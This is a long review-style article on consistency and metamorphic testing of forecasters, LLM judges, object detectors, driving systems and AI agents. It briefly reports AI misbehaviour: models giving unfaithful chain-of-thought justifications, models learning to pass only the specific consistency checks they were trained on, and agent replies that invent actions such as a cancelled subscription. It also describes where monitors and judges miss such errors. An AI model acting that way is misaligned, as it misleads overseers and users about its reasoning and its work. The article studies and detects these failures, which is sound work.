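Answers of 0.5 and 0.6 score about 0.01, and answers of 0.5 and 0.51 score about 0.0001. The sum of 0.89 and 0.01 misses 1 by ten points, as the sum of 0.5 and 0.6 does, but that pair scores 0.057 because the logarithm gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1. That seems right for forecasts, since 1% and 11% differ much more for most purposes than 50% and 60%.

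Paleka and colleagues count a group as a failure if it scores 0.01 or more. By the same definition, the mayor example scores only about 0.002, because the trader's best move, changing the three prices to roughly 0.578, 0.477 and 0.055, earns very little. The example would therefore pass, although its answers are provably incoherent. Some tolerance is sensible because a forecaster's answers vary a little from run to run, but a pass shows at best that the answers are nearly coherent.

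Even with this tolerance, o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed 58% of negation checks and 56% of paraphrase checks on the questions from forecasting sites. Larger groups didn't clearly fail more often. Among checks that use four answers, o1-mini failed 65% of those that link "and" with "or", but 30% of those that test a chain of conditional probabilities. The form of the relation seems to matter more than the number of answers. Negation and paraphrase require equality, so any sizeable deviation is a failure, whereas monotonicity only sets a limit, and o1-mini failed that check 27% of the time.

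### Whether consistent forecasters are accurate

Because the outcomes were already known, Paleka and colleagues could compare consistency with accuracy. They measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster that always answers 50% gets 0.25.

The correlations below are between the arbitrage metric and the Brier score, so a positive number means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate. The third column is derived from the formulas and shows the result for a forecaster that answers 50% to every question.

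| Check | Answers | Always 50% | Forecasting sites | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 2 | Passes | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 2 | Passes | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Monotonicity (A implies B) | 2 | Passes | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Limits on "A and B" | 3 | Passes | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Limits on "A or B" | 3 | Passes | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 3 | Fails | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional probability | 3 | Fails | 0.92 | 0.71 |
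| Chain of two conditional probabilities | 4 | Fails | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) | 4 | Passes | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| P(A) as an average over B and not B | 4 | Passes | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten together | | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The aggregate correlations are fairly strong, and a second metric, based on statistical testing, gives stronger ones (0.85 and 0.66). But the correlation varies widely between individual checks. On the news questions, forecasters that did better on the negation check tended to be slightly less accurate.

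The checks that a forecaster would fail by always answering 50% also tend to be the most informative. On the news questions, the three such checks have the three highest correlations, and on the other set of questions, the two conditional checks have the two highest. This may partly be luck, but there is a plausible reason for it: to satisfy a conditional relation, a model has to take some view on how two events are connected, and a cautious answer near 50% isn't enough.

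The evidence comes from eight models, each prompted in at most two ways, which makes at most sixteen forecasters. Better models are often both more consistent and more accurate, so the two could be correlated without one causing the other. But the error rate on MMLU, a general knowledge test, correlated less strongly with the Brier score (0.55 and 0.38) than the checks did, so the checks seem to measure something more specific than general ability. A correlation across forecasters helps people choose a forecaster, but not identify which of its forecasts to distrust.

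Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 groups of questions about events up to 2028. The checks can rank forecasters on these questions years before Brier scores can be calculated.

### Forecasts from current models

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. They showed each model 60 days of a stock's returns and asked for the probabilities of 14 events about the next day's return, each in a separate session. The events were built from four ranges of returns, such as "in the lowest range" or "in one of the middle two". A linear program then found the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked that any combination of bets at those probabilities could make.

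In one particularly bad case, a model gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 for two neighbouring ranges and 0.8167 for the two combined. The first two add up to 0.7833. As in the mayor example, any two of these answers are compatible, but all three together are not.

The average profit varied about a hundredfold between models, from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores varied far less, from 0.197 to 0.216. The two measures ranked the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.91. This supports the earlier finding on newer models, though only for stock returns. Some models' training data may have covered the test period, which could have improved their accuracy.

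The experiment also separates the effect of judging answers together from the effect of having more inputs, a control that the steering tests lacked. Adding events to a set can never lower the guaranteed profit, so a larger set will usually look worse. Andrews and Sarkar therefore compared sets with the same number of events. In half of the sets, the joint events added up to one of the single events. These linked sets gave higher profits than the others, by 0.001 for two stocks and 0.002 for two days. The differences are small, but comparable to the same model's total profit of 0.002 on the simple questions.

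When the model answered all 14 questions in a single prompt, the incoherence almost disappeared. Irrelevant remarks, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", made its separate answers significantly less coherent. A test that puts all the linked questions in one prompt can therefore miss incoherence that users will meet when they ask the questions one at a time. This probably explains why *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which scored the probabilities that models gave to the different outcomes of an event, found most models excellent at keeping those probabilities in logical order.

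A forecaster with access to the news can still be incoherent. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested a GPT-5.1 forecaster with web search. Its mean squared error on negation was 0.047, which corresponds to its probabilities for a question and its opposite adding up to about 22 percentage points more or less than 100%.

### Fifty-seven rules

The same logic applies to a model that judges whether a chatbot's reply breaks a set of rules. The reply breaks the set if it breaks any one rule, so the verdict on the set is a disjunction of the verdicts on the individual rules. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, tested this with six judges on 500 conversations and 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's published specification for its models.

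A chatbot told a parent that melatonin was generally considered safe for a ten-year-old and told the parent to try it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule against regulated advice, but found none when given all 57 rules. Those two answers prove the contradiction, but a tester may have to ask about all 57 rules separately to find the one that clashes. The opposite contradiction, in which the model finds that the reply breaks the set but no single rule, would take all 58 answers to prove, and it hardly ever occurred.

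With two rules, the judges contradicted themselves in roughly 10–30% of conversations, and with all 57 rules, in 40–80%. Some increase is inevitable, because if a judge wrongly reported a violation 1% of the time for each rule, independently, 44% of good replies would appear to break at least one of the 57. Comparing verdicts on the same rule gives stronger evidence. For about 65–79% of the rules, depending on the judge, the verdicts changed significantly when the other rules were present, almost always towards leniency. The more lenient verdicts may be correct, because a judge that sees only one rule may be too strict.

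### The same answer to opposite questions

Yes-or-no answers can contradict each other in the same way. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models questions such as whether one film came out later than another, then asked again with the films swapped. They removed ambiguous cases, leaving 4,834 pairs in which exactly one answer should have been yes. Some models regularly answered yes to both questions or no to both.

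Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered no in 198 of 200 runs, and in one of these it correctly reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it still answered no in 126 of 200 runs. This time it argued that "south of" has no practical meaning for places so far apart. A reader who saw only one of these arguments might accept it.

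A tester could catch the wrong answer with an atlas, without asking the second question, but needs both responses to see that the model changed its standard of reasoning and still reached the same answer. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that the written reasoning is sometimes a justification for an answer the model was already inclined to give. They acknowledge that the new wording may instead have made the model recall different facts.

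They sampled ten answers to each question and counted a pair only if three conditions held. The accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points, the model had to lean towards yes or no by at least 5% on similar questions, and the less accurate answers had to go in the direction of that lean. Although the rule is stated in terms of accuracy, it doesn't require an answer key, because the correct answers to the two questions are opposites. The first condition therefore means that at least 15 of the 20 answers were the same, and the third means that those answers matched the lean.

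By this strict count, rates ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking (two pairs) to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini. All 15 production models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Circles in preferences

A judge that chose at random between each pair of three answers would produce a circle (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, or the reverse) a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible results are circles. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that GPT-3.5-Turbo did little better, producing circles in 21–23% of cases. GPT-4-Turbo produced them in 4% of cases when the answers came from models of clearly different quality, and in 8.5% when all three models were about equally good. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers, reports rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

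These circles arise partly because judges favour an answer for its position in the prompt. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, swapping the order of the answers changed at least one of the three verdicts for more than 96% of instructions. GPT-4-Turbo still produced some circles where the order made no difference.

Averaging hides most of this. Over the whole set of instructions, the win rates GPT-4-Turbo gave 20 models contained no circles. But many rankings compare every model with one fixed opponent, and the choice of opponent affected the results. When each of the 20 models took a turn as the opponent, only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. Comparing every model with every other gave a ranking slightly closer to that of human voters (a correlation of 96.4% instead of 95.0%), but required many more comparisons.

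A circle may also mean that the model has more than one consistent ranking. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, to compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might hit. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

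If a model applied a single ranking with some random error, a strong preference for A over B and a preference for B over C should give at least as strong a preference for A over C. The models broke this rule too often for chance to explain, even with the wording and order held fixed. Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model draws on several rankings, much as voters with sensible individual views can produce a circular majority. A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. But in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fitted mixture put almost all its weight on one ranking, so the explanation doesn't cover every case.

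If a model's comparisons form a circle, they don't come from a single ranking. When the model is comparing half-lives, at least one answer must then be false, but a circle among jokes or moral dilemmas shows only the lack of a single ranking, and whether that is a fault depends on what the model is for. A model that judges which of two products to recommend probably needs one ranking.

### Coherent and wrong

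Andrews and Sarkar observe that a forecaster can be perfectly coherent while being certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. Like the planner that returns 0 km for every route, it passes coherence tests because its wrong answers are consistent with one another.

Coherence does guarantee a small gain in accuracy. Replacing an incoherent set of probabilities with the nearest coherent set, measured by Euclidean distance, lowers the total squared error whatever happens. This is a known result, which Dragonevskiy extends to partial checks. In the mayor example, the nearest coherent answers are 0.583, 0.483 and 0.067, and they have a lower total squared error than the original three whether the mayor wins or loses, and whatever the turnout. But in the worst case the improvement is only 0.0008, on a total of at least 0.41.

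Yuan and colleagues compared this repair with several others:

| Repair | Brier score | Violations of sums that should equal 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the nearest coherent set | 2.8% better | 100% fewer |
| Ask a language model to reconcile the answers | 4.0% worse | 100% fewer |
| Average ten runs of each question | 6.6% better | 42% fewer |
| Train a model to reconcile answers and reasoning | 9.3% better | 86% fewer |

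The last column measures the size of the violations, not just their number. The two repairs that removed every contradiction were the least accurate of the four, so consistency alone was a poor basis for choosing among them. The trained model uses the reasoning behind each forecast as well as the probabilities, and without the reasoning its gain shrank to 2.7%. Yuan and colleagues included the ten-run average because their own method also uses extra runs. The average produced a gain more than two thirds as large as their method's.

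Training on consistency is appealing because it needs no correct answers. *Position* (2026) argues that it could address a wide range of failures in language models. But a model may learn to pass only the particular checks used. Fluri and colleagues saw a mild form of this when they told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer both. Its strong violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% for negation, but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% for paraphrase and from 58.8% to 68.6% for Bayes' rule. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that generates linked questions and corrects its answers to remove the sure profits. It became more consistent on the checks it used, but did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy.

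Training for accuracy doesn't always improve results on every check either. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a small model on forecasting questions and then ran the ten checks on it. Violations fell by 15% overall and by 75% on the "A and B" check, but they rose on the negation check.

Dragonevskiy trained small models against a simulated trader that looked for sure profits. The profit the trader could make from inconsistent probabilities for a statement and its negation fell about a hundredfold, but half the runs ended with models that gave uninformative answers to everything. Adding a term that rewarded well-calibrated probabilities prevented this. A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, had almost no remaining incoherence, and most of its probabilities were very close to 0 or 1. A few questions with known outcomes would help a tester check whether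 such confidence is justified, because a confident wrong answer gets a Brier score near 1.

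## Checking a running system across successive inputs

A camera on a car produces related inputs automatically, whereas someone has to write the linked questions for a forecaster. The camera may take 30 pictures a second, and neighbouring pictures show almost the same scene. The driving system processes every picture anyway, so comparing its successive outputs requires no extra runs, and the check can run on the road as well as in the laboratory.

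### A car that vanishes for one frame

An object detector is a model that draws a box around each object it finds in an image. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) shows a real case in which a detector found a car in the first of three consecutive frames, missed it in the second, and found it again in the same place in the third.

Anyone with a label for frame 2 can see the mistake from that frame alone. Without labels, no single frame's output looks wrong, because some roads are empty and some aren't. The outputs for frames 1 and 2 are consistent with a car that has just left, and those for frames 2 and 3 with a car that has just arrived. Only all three together show that a car apparently left and came back within a fifteenth of a second.

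If a detector reports a car in frames 1 and 3 but not in frame 2, it made a mistake, unless something briefly hid the car. The three outputs don't show which frames it got wrong, since it may have missed a real car in frame 2 or reported one that wasn't there in frames 1 and 3.

A simple pair check, which requires neighbouring frames to contain the same objects, raises a false alarm whenever a car drives into or out of view. The three-frame check allows one arrival or departure and fails only if a car appears and then disappears, or disappears and then reappears. Two frames can be enough if the check also uses the car's position. A car passing at 108 km/h moves one metre between frames, so a car some way ahead in the middle of the picture can't be out of view by the next frame.

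This *flicker* is common. Tung, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough*, measured it in four detectors on videos of streets and public places. For two neighbouring frames, their measure is

consistency = (objects in both frames − objects detected in only one of them) / objects in both frames

In one example, two frames taken 0.03 seconds apart show the same four people. The detector missed a woman in one frame and a man in the other. It found three of the four people each time, so its accuracy stayed at 75%, but its consistency was only (4 − 2)/4 = 50%. Comparing the number of people found would not have revealed the inconsistency, so a check has to match each person across frames.

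Average consistency ranged from 83.2% to 97.1%, depending on the detector and the video. Even at 97.1%, a detector running at 30 frames a second would lose or regain each object nearly once a second on average. (These detectors are several years old, but *flicker* still needs special handling in *Albireo* (2026), a framework for running detectors on small devices.)

### Every frame as a test case

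Metamorphic tests of video software usually use a whole video as the source input and an altered copy as the follow-up. *In-place metamorphic testing and exploration* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) instead treats each frame as a test case and checks relations between frames of the same video, with one frame as the source input and another as the follow-up. Because the tester doesn't need to make an altered copy, the method also suits a system that is already in use.

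They applied it to the camera software of Apollo, Baidu's self-driving system, and found previously unknown failures in which the software didn't detect obstacles or detected them incorrectly.

*Metamorphic Testing Harness for the Baidu Apollo Perception-Camera Module* (2023) tested the same software by altering the frames, much as the steering experiments did. Brightening one region of a scene made the software identify obstacles inconsistently, both in single frames and in sequences. Altered frames can cover conditions missing from a recording, but each one requires another execution. In-place testing needs fewer executions but finds only failures in scenes the camera filmed.

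### Assertions over successive outputs

The study by Kang and colleagues is the origin of *consistency assertions*, which turn such checks into a few lines of code. They are a kind of *model assertion*, a function that takes a model's inputs and outputs and returns a score for how serious an apparent error is. For a consistency assertion, the developer supplies three things:

- an identifier for each output, such as the name of a person on television;
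- any attributes that should stay the same for that identifier, such as hair colour;
- a time T, the shortest period for which something may plausibly appear or disappear.

By default, the assertion allows a system's output to change at most once within T seconds. For software that reads heart signals, T is 30 seconds, because European guidelines require at least 30 seconds of signal to diagnose atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. The assertion fails if the software's reading goes from fibrillation to normal and back within that time.

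Kang and colleagues examined 50 alarms from each of six assertions by hand:

| Assertion | Outputs compared | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| A face on TV news keeps its attributes | Faces within one scene | 100% |
| Heart rhythm doesn't switch back and forth | Successive readings | 100% |
| A car doesn't vanish briefly ("flicker") | Successive frames | 96% |
| A car doesn't appear only briefly ("appear") | Successive frames | 88% |
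| Camera and laser scanner agree | Two sensors at one moment | 98% |
| Three vehicles don't overlap heavily | Boxes within one frame | 100% |

Cars in a video have no identifiers, so the software has to match boxes that show the same car in different frames. Matching mistakes caused the false alarms in the flicker check (two out of 50) and the appear check (six out of 50). If these mistakes also count as errors, both checks have 100% precision.

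The last assertion in the table checks one frame at a time and also raised no false alarms, so high precision doesn't depend on comparing frames. Fifty alarms are also a small sample, and even when all 50 are real errors, the true share of false alarms could still be about 7%. The television footage consisted of segments that researchers already knew were problematic.

Precision also leaves out the errors that raise no alarm. What Kang and colleagues do show is that the assertions catch some errors that another common method would miss. Many monitors look for outputs in which the model has low confidence, but some of the errors here had higher confidence than about 94% of all boxes. (A missed car has no box and so no confidence. For flicker they used the average of the surrounding boxes.)

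A gap between two detections can also supply a training label, because software can estimate where the missing box should be. Training a detector on 1,000 frames labelled this way, 750 of which had triggered the flicker check, raised its score on a standard accuracy measure from 34.4 to 49.9. *Unsupervised Hard Example Mining from Videos for Improved Object Detection* (2018) had already collected isolated gaps for training. In a sample of 300 frames, about 94% of the gaps for faces and 83% of those for pedestrians were real misses. A gap is not always a miss, because an object that is briefly hidden also leaves one.

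The precision figures don't carry over to every task. In *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022) looked for objects that human labellers had missed in recordings from self-driving cars. With the alarms from the hand-written consistency assertion in random order, only 32% of the top ten were real on a public dataset and 49% on an internal one. Sorting the alarms by the detector's confidence raised this to 39% and 71%. Their new system, Fixy, reached 69% and 76%. It learns from existing labels which sizes and speeds are normal for each kind of object, then ranks the detections that no human labelled by how plausible they are over time.

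### Steady errors, changing scenes and late alarms

A detector that finds nothing in any frame is 0% accurate and 100% consistent, as Tung and colleagues point out. Consistency checks can also miss less extreme errors that persist across frames. In one recording, a model reported a truck wrongly in several consecutive frames, so neither the flicker check nor the appear check raised an alarm. Fixy ranked this error highly because the boxes overlapped from frame to frame in an unlikely way. After the experimenters removed everything the hand-written assertions could find, 82% of Fixy's top ten alarms in five scenes were still real errors.

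Real scenes also change in ways that look like flicker. *LEOD* (2023), a method for training detectors with few labels, discards any object that it can't follow for six time steps. This removed correct detections of fast oncoming cars, which were in view for fewer steps. It also removed a correct detection of a car because the detector found the car once and then missed it. In the Fixy study, other vehicles hid a motorcycle for all but a fraction of a second, and both the labellers and an internal audit overlooked it. With T set to one second, a consistency assertion would have flagged a correct detection of that motorcycle.

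These checks work only if successive frames are close together in time. In 2020, Kang and colleagues left the flicker check out of one driving experiment because the dataset had only two frames a second. At that rate, a car travelling at 50 km/h moves about seven metres between frames.

The timing of the alarm is a bigger problem on the road. A flicker check fails only when the car reappears, by which time the detector has already recovered. If the detector misses the car for 0.8 seconds, a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h covers 11 metres before the check fails. If the detector never finds the car again, the check never fails, because it permits one disappearance. A flicker check is therefore much better suited to finding the detector's weaknesses in recorded drives than to preventing a collision.

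Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they had not thoroughly evaluated their assertions in real-time systems. Fixy takes up to five seconds to process a 15-second scene, which is fast enough for people who check labels afterwards, but it isn't designed for live use. When an established object goes missing, *Albireo* immediately reports the object's expected current position, at most twice in a row, without waiting to see whether the detector finds the object again. As a result, it will sometimes report a car that is no longer there.

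### Monitoring uncertainty while driving

*MarMot* (Ayerdi, Iriarte, Valle and colleagues, 2025) uses metamorphic relations to estimate how uncertain a driving system is at each moment. The aim is to recognize situations where the system is likely to fail, for instance by driving off the road. An alarm can therefore be useful even if the latest steering command was correct.

They tried five relations on a small physical vehicle and a simulated one. External anomalies were conditions such as fog, and internal ones were defects such as a neural network trained on wrong labels.

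| Vehicle | External anomalies identified | Internal anomalies identified |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Up to 65% | Up to 100% |
| Simulated | Up to 54% | Up to 88% |

Ayerdi and colleagues conclude that MarMot does better than three other kinds of monitor or about as well. SelfOracle tries to reconstruct the camera image and raises an alarm when the reconstruction is poor, which suggests that the scene is unfamiliar. An ensemble runs several separately trained networks and looks for disagreement. MC Dropout runs one network several times, with different parts switched off at random, and measures how much the answers vary. (Detection rates like these need false-alarm rates beside them, because a monitor that sounds all the time identifies every anomaly.)

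The number of extra executions depends on the relation. Comparing the steering for the current frame with that for the previous one needs none. If a relation mirrors the current frame and requires the opposite steering, the driving network has to run once more for each altered copy, and those runs must finish before the alarm can be useful. An ensemble and MC Dropout also need several network runs per frame, while SelfOracle needs one run of a separate model.

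### Scoring an AI agent's run

An AI agent that uses tools also produces a series of outputs. Suppose an agent handling a complaint refunds £40 at step 4 and refunds the same £40 again at step 9. Each refund may look correct alone, and the error is visible only when the two are checked together. *DENSE* (2026), a method by which agents learn from earlier attempts, has a model score all the actions of a run together because later events can show that an action that seemed reasonable was redundant or that the agent had to undo it.

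Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, compared the two ways of reading a run. They collected records of failed tasks from teams of AI agents, and experts marked the agent responsible and the earliest step that, if corrected, would have led to success. GPT-4o then tried to find both. In the records from one hand-built team, the results were:

| Method | Right agent | Right step | Within five steps | Tokens |
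|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole record at once | 57.0% | 4.4% | 43.1% | 17,106 |
| One step at a time | 36.0% | 7.9% | 33.6% | 87,720 |

Reading the whole record was better for finding the agent responsible and the approximate place of the mistake, while going step by step was slightly better for finding the exact step. The step-by-step method stops at the first apparent mistake without checking later steps, so a harmless early slip can end the search. A combined method first found the agent from the whole record and then examined that agent's steps. It raised the share of exact steps found to 12.3% and used 149,177 tokens. All these runs had failed, so the experiment doesn't measure how often either method would flag a step in a successful run. The experiment also used GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

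*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) did include successful runs. In a simulated customer-support desk, a script handles each request correctly, and a program then inserts one error into a copy of the run, such as issuing a refund without the required eligibility check. Four of the six types of error leave the final reply to the customer unchanged.

A 14-billion-parameter model used as a judge, and given only the request and the reply, flagged between 34% and 76% of the errors in each of these four types. But it flagged the correct originals just as often, because their requests and replies were identical to those of the faulty runs. Comparing each faulty run with its original is in effect a pair check on the judge, and it shows that the judge detected none of these errors. A smaller judge given every step flagged 99% of all faulty runs, but also 100% of the correct ones.

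When the 14-billion-parameter model saw all the steps and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 errors of these four types and none of the 100 correct runs. When Mohammadi showed it the steps but told it to judge only the reply, it flagged the faulty runs 69 percentage points more often than their originals, so most of the improvement came from seeing the steps and the rest from the instruction.

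The step-checking judge did badly when the error was in the reply. One altered reply ended with "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although no subscription appeared in the run. The judge confirmed that all six steps followed the procedure and passed the run. Across four invented promises of this kind, it caught one every time and the other three only once in 42 runs. To catch them, a judge has to compare the reply with the steps as well as check that each step is correct.

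The results are less clear-cut for errors that an agent makes by itself. Mohammadi had the same model act as the agent in 60 runs, and automatic checks found 13 failures, all runs that stopped too early. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of these and the step-checking judge flagged 6. But the reply-only judge also flagged 18 of the other 47 runs, compared with 4 for the step-checking judge. These results come from one simulated desk and two small models, so the rates may be quite different elsewhere.

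Many evaluation systems make several model calls per run, judging steps or stretches separately, then combining the results. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes a single call on a shortened record of the whole run, which limits the cost of evaluating agents in regular use. If the shortened record leaves out details that matter, the judge will miss errors, as the reply-only judge did.

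Even a complete record may not show the failure. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) scores agents from their records, and acknowledges that this can't confirm whether a database changed when the record doesn't show it. Checking the database after the run would show whether it changed. But if the agent skipped the eligibility check and still refunded the right amount, the database check would miss the error, because the amount would be the same as after a correct run.

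## Comparing the approaches fairly

In the support-desk simulation, the judges all read the same runs, so differences in what they caught came from what they were shown and how they were told to judge. Comparisons of group tests with single tests are rarely this well controlled. A group test usually uses more inputs, and sometimes a stricter threshold, as well as judging the inputs together, so if it reports more failures, any of these could be the reason.

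### A trial with four arms

A fair trial would give every approach the same number of executions, say 3,000:

- *Originals*: run 3,000 ordinary inputs and judge each output singly.
- *Enlarged*: run 1,000 of those inputs plus two follow-ups for each, and judge each output singly.
- *Pairs*: take the outputs of the Enlarged arm and compare them two at a time within each metamorphic group.
- *Groups*: take the same outputs again and judge all three in each group together.

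Enlarged, Pairs and Groups share their runs, so the whole trial takes only 5,000 executions. Each step down the list changes one thing:

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Enlarged minus Originals | Whether follow-up inputs cause more failures than the same number of fresh inputs |
| Pairs minus Enlarged | What comparing two outputs adds or loses |
| Groups minus Pairs | What judging three or more outputs together adds |

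Comparing Groups directly with Originals would mix all three effects. Net differences can also mislead. If Enlarged and Pairs each find 50 faults but have only 20 in common, the net difference is zero, even though running both finds 80. The trial should therefore also report the faults that only one arm found.

The per-input check has to be practical to run on every output. If it were a complete oracle, the only additional failures Pairs and Groups could find would be ones like preference circles.

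Pairs and Groups should use the same tolerance, which they did not in the red-car example. Matching their tolerance to that of the single-output arms is harder, because a tolerance around a reference answer is looser than the same tolerance between two outputs. One solution is to set each arm's tolerance so that all the arms produce the same number of false alarms.

Someone who doesn't know which arm raised an alarm then has to confirm that it is a real fault, and each fault counts once. In an ordinary program, a fault is whatever one repair would fix. A language model has no faulty line to repair, and *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), an overview of metamorphic testing for these models, notes that the cause may lie somewhere in billions of parameters. For a language model, the trial could instead count each wrong answer once, however many checks it fails.

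The faulty route planner shows how much depends on what the tester counts. Working it through by hand for all 20 trips between the five towns gives eight wrong answers. (This assumes that from E, which is equally far from A and B, the planner moves to A first.) The same 20 answers, judged in four ways, give:

| Check | Wrong answers exposed | Bug found? |
|---|---|---|
| Singly: the route uses only roads on the map | 0 of 8 | No |
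| Singly: the route is no longer than the direct road, if there is one | 3 of 8 | Yes |
| In pairs: both directions have the same length | 4 of 8 | Yes |
| In threes: going through another town is never shorter | 8 of 8 | Yes |

The three-town relation finds twice as many wrong answers as reversal. But all eight wrong answers come from one bug, so the relation, reversal and the direct-road check each find one fault.

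### Relations against assertions

An experiment in Hong Kong came close to comparing Enlarged with Pairs. Hu, Zhang and colleagues first reported it in *An Empirical Comparison between Direct and Indirect Test Result Checking Approaches* (2006), and Zhang, Chan and colleagues added further analysis in *An Experimental Study to Compare the Use of Metamorphic Testing and Assertion Checking* (2009). The experiment compared metamorphic relations with *assertions*, which are conditions that a programmer writes into the source code and that the program checks as it runs. An assertion checks a single execution, though it can use the program's internal state as well as its output.

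The testers were 38 postgraduates on a software testing course. After six hours of training, they wrote relations and assertions for three Java programs of under 300 lines each. A tool then made 674 copies of the programs, each with one small change, such as a different operator. The experimenters removed 98 copies that behaved exactly like the originals, which left 576 faulty ones.

Both methods ran on the same inputs, including the follow-ups, so extra inputs can't explain the result. Each faulty copy also counts once, and nobody can doubt that it is faulty. The table gives the share of faulty copies that each method caught, for the average student and for all the students' work combined:

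| Program | Relations, average | Relations, combined | Assertions, average | Assertions, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a pattern in a text | 60% | 98% | 40% | 81% |
| Evaluates logical expressions | 63% | 95% | 39% | 78% |
| Sorts a table of transactions | 59% | 83% | 37% | 63% |

Zhang, Chan and colleagues conclude that judging several executions collectively is more effective than using just one. The evidence is good for the checks that these students wrote, but it doesn't show what the best single-output checks could do. 74% of the students surveyed had at most two months' experience with assertions. For the text search, the students' combined assertions caught twice as many faulty copies as the average student's, so most students missed conditions that others had thought of.

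For the text search, a complete check takes only a few lines of code. It tries every position and confirms that the pattern occurs at the position the program returned and nowhere earlier. On the same inputs, this check would catch every faulty copy that the relations exposed.

The students wrote fewer relations than assertions, on average 2.7 to 5 per program compared with 7 to 11, but caught more with the relations. The relations also took longer, with a median of 2.5 to 4 hours per program compared with 1.5 to 2 hours for assertions. Some of that time went into writing code to generate follow-up inputs, which the assertions then used without adding to their own time.

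The choice of relation could matter more than the number of inputs. Four students wrote only one relation for the text search: adding text at the end must not move the first match. They never caught more than 60% of the faulty copies, however many inputs they used. Some students with better relations caught more than 80% with only four source inputs. In one of these relations, the tester cuts off everything before the match, and the match must then be at the very start. Another takes three runs and applies when a pattern is missing from one text but present in another. The tester joins the two texts, and the pattern must appear no later than its place in the second text plus the length of the first. Neither report gives separate results for relations over two runs and over three, so the experiment doesn't show how Pairs compares with Groups.

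In a further test, the experimenters also put bugs into the relations. The average share of faulty copies "detected" rose from 59–72% to 91–95%, which Zhang, Chan and colleagues call encouraging. But a broken relation can fail on a correct program, so the increase may be mostly false alarms.

### Relations against a full oracle

The claim that three to six diverse relations reveal at least 90% of the faults an oracle can detect comes from Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2014), in *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?*. Their experiment shows something slightly different. It covered five Java programs (the later review incorrectly says six), including ones that multiply matrices or decide which items to pack into several knapsacks. Students with no experience of metamorphic testing wrote 99 valid relations for them, and a tool made 4,733 faulty copies of the programs.

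Liu, Kuo and colleagues compared three ways of finding the faulty copies, each with about 1,000 executions per copy:

- *Crashes only*: 1,000 random inputs, with nothing counting as a failure unless the program crashes or hangs.
- *Full oracle*: the same 1,000 inputs, with every output compared with that of the correct program.
- *Relations*: fewer random inputs, plus enough follow-ups to bring the total to about 1,000.

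If a tester uses two relations, one with a single follow-up and one with two, each source input requires four executions, including its own. A budget of 1,000 executions therefore covers only 250 source inputs. Studies should reduce the number of source inputs like this to hold executions equal, but few do.

The score for a set of relations is

(faults found by relations − faults found by crashes) / (faults found by the oracle − faults found by crashes)

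so 0 means no better than waiting for crashes, and 1 means as good as the oracle. The 90% in the claim is 0.9 on this scale. If crashes alone revealed 60 faults and the oracle revealed 100, the relations would have to reveal 96.

Reaching 0.9 took three to six relations on average, depending on the program. They were chosen arbitrarily from the students' relations, without regard to diversity. Of the 99 relations, 19 reached 0.9 alone and 14 stayed below 0.1.

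The experimenters tested diversity separately. Four assessors sorted the relations into piles by similarity, and the experimenters then drew from different piles. In 14 of the 20 combinations of assessor and program, this gave significantly better and more dependable results than drawing at random. The study doesn't report how much better, so it's hard to tell how much effort a tester should put into finding diverse relations.

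When all the relations for a program were used together, the scores were 0.96, 1.00, 1.02, 1.03 and 1.18. In three programs, the relations found more faults than a complete oracle did. They could not have done this on the same inputs, but some follow-up inputs triggered faults that none of the 1,000 random inputs had.

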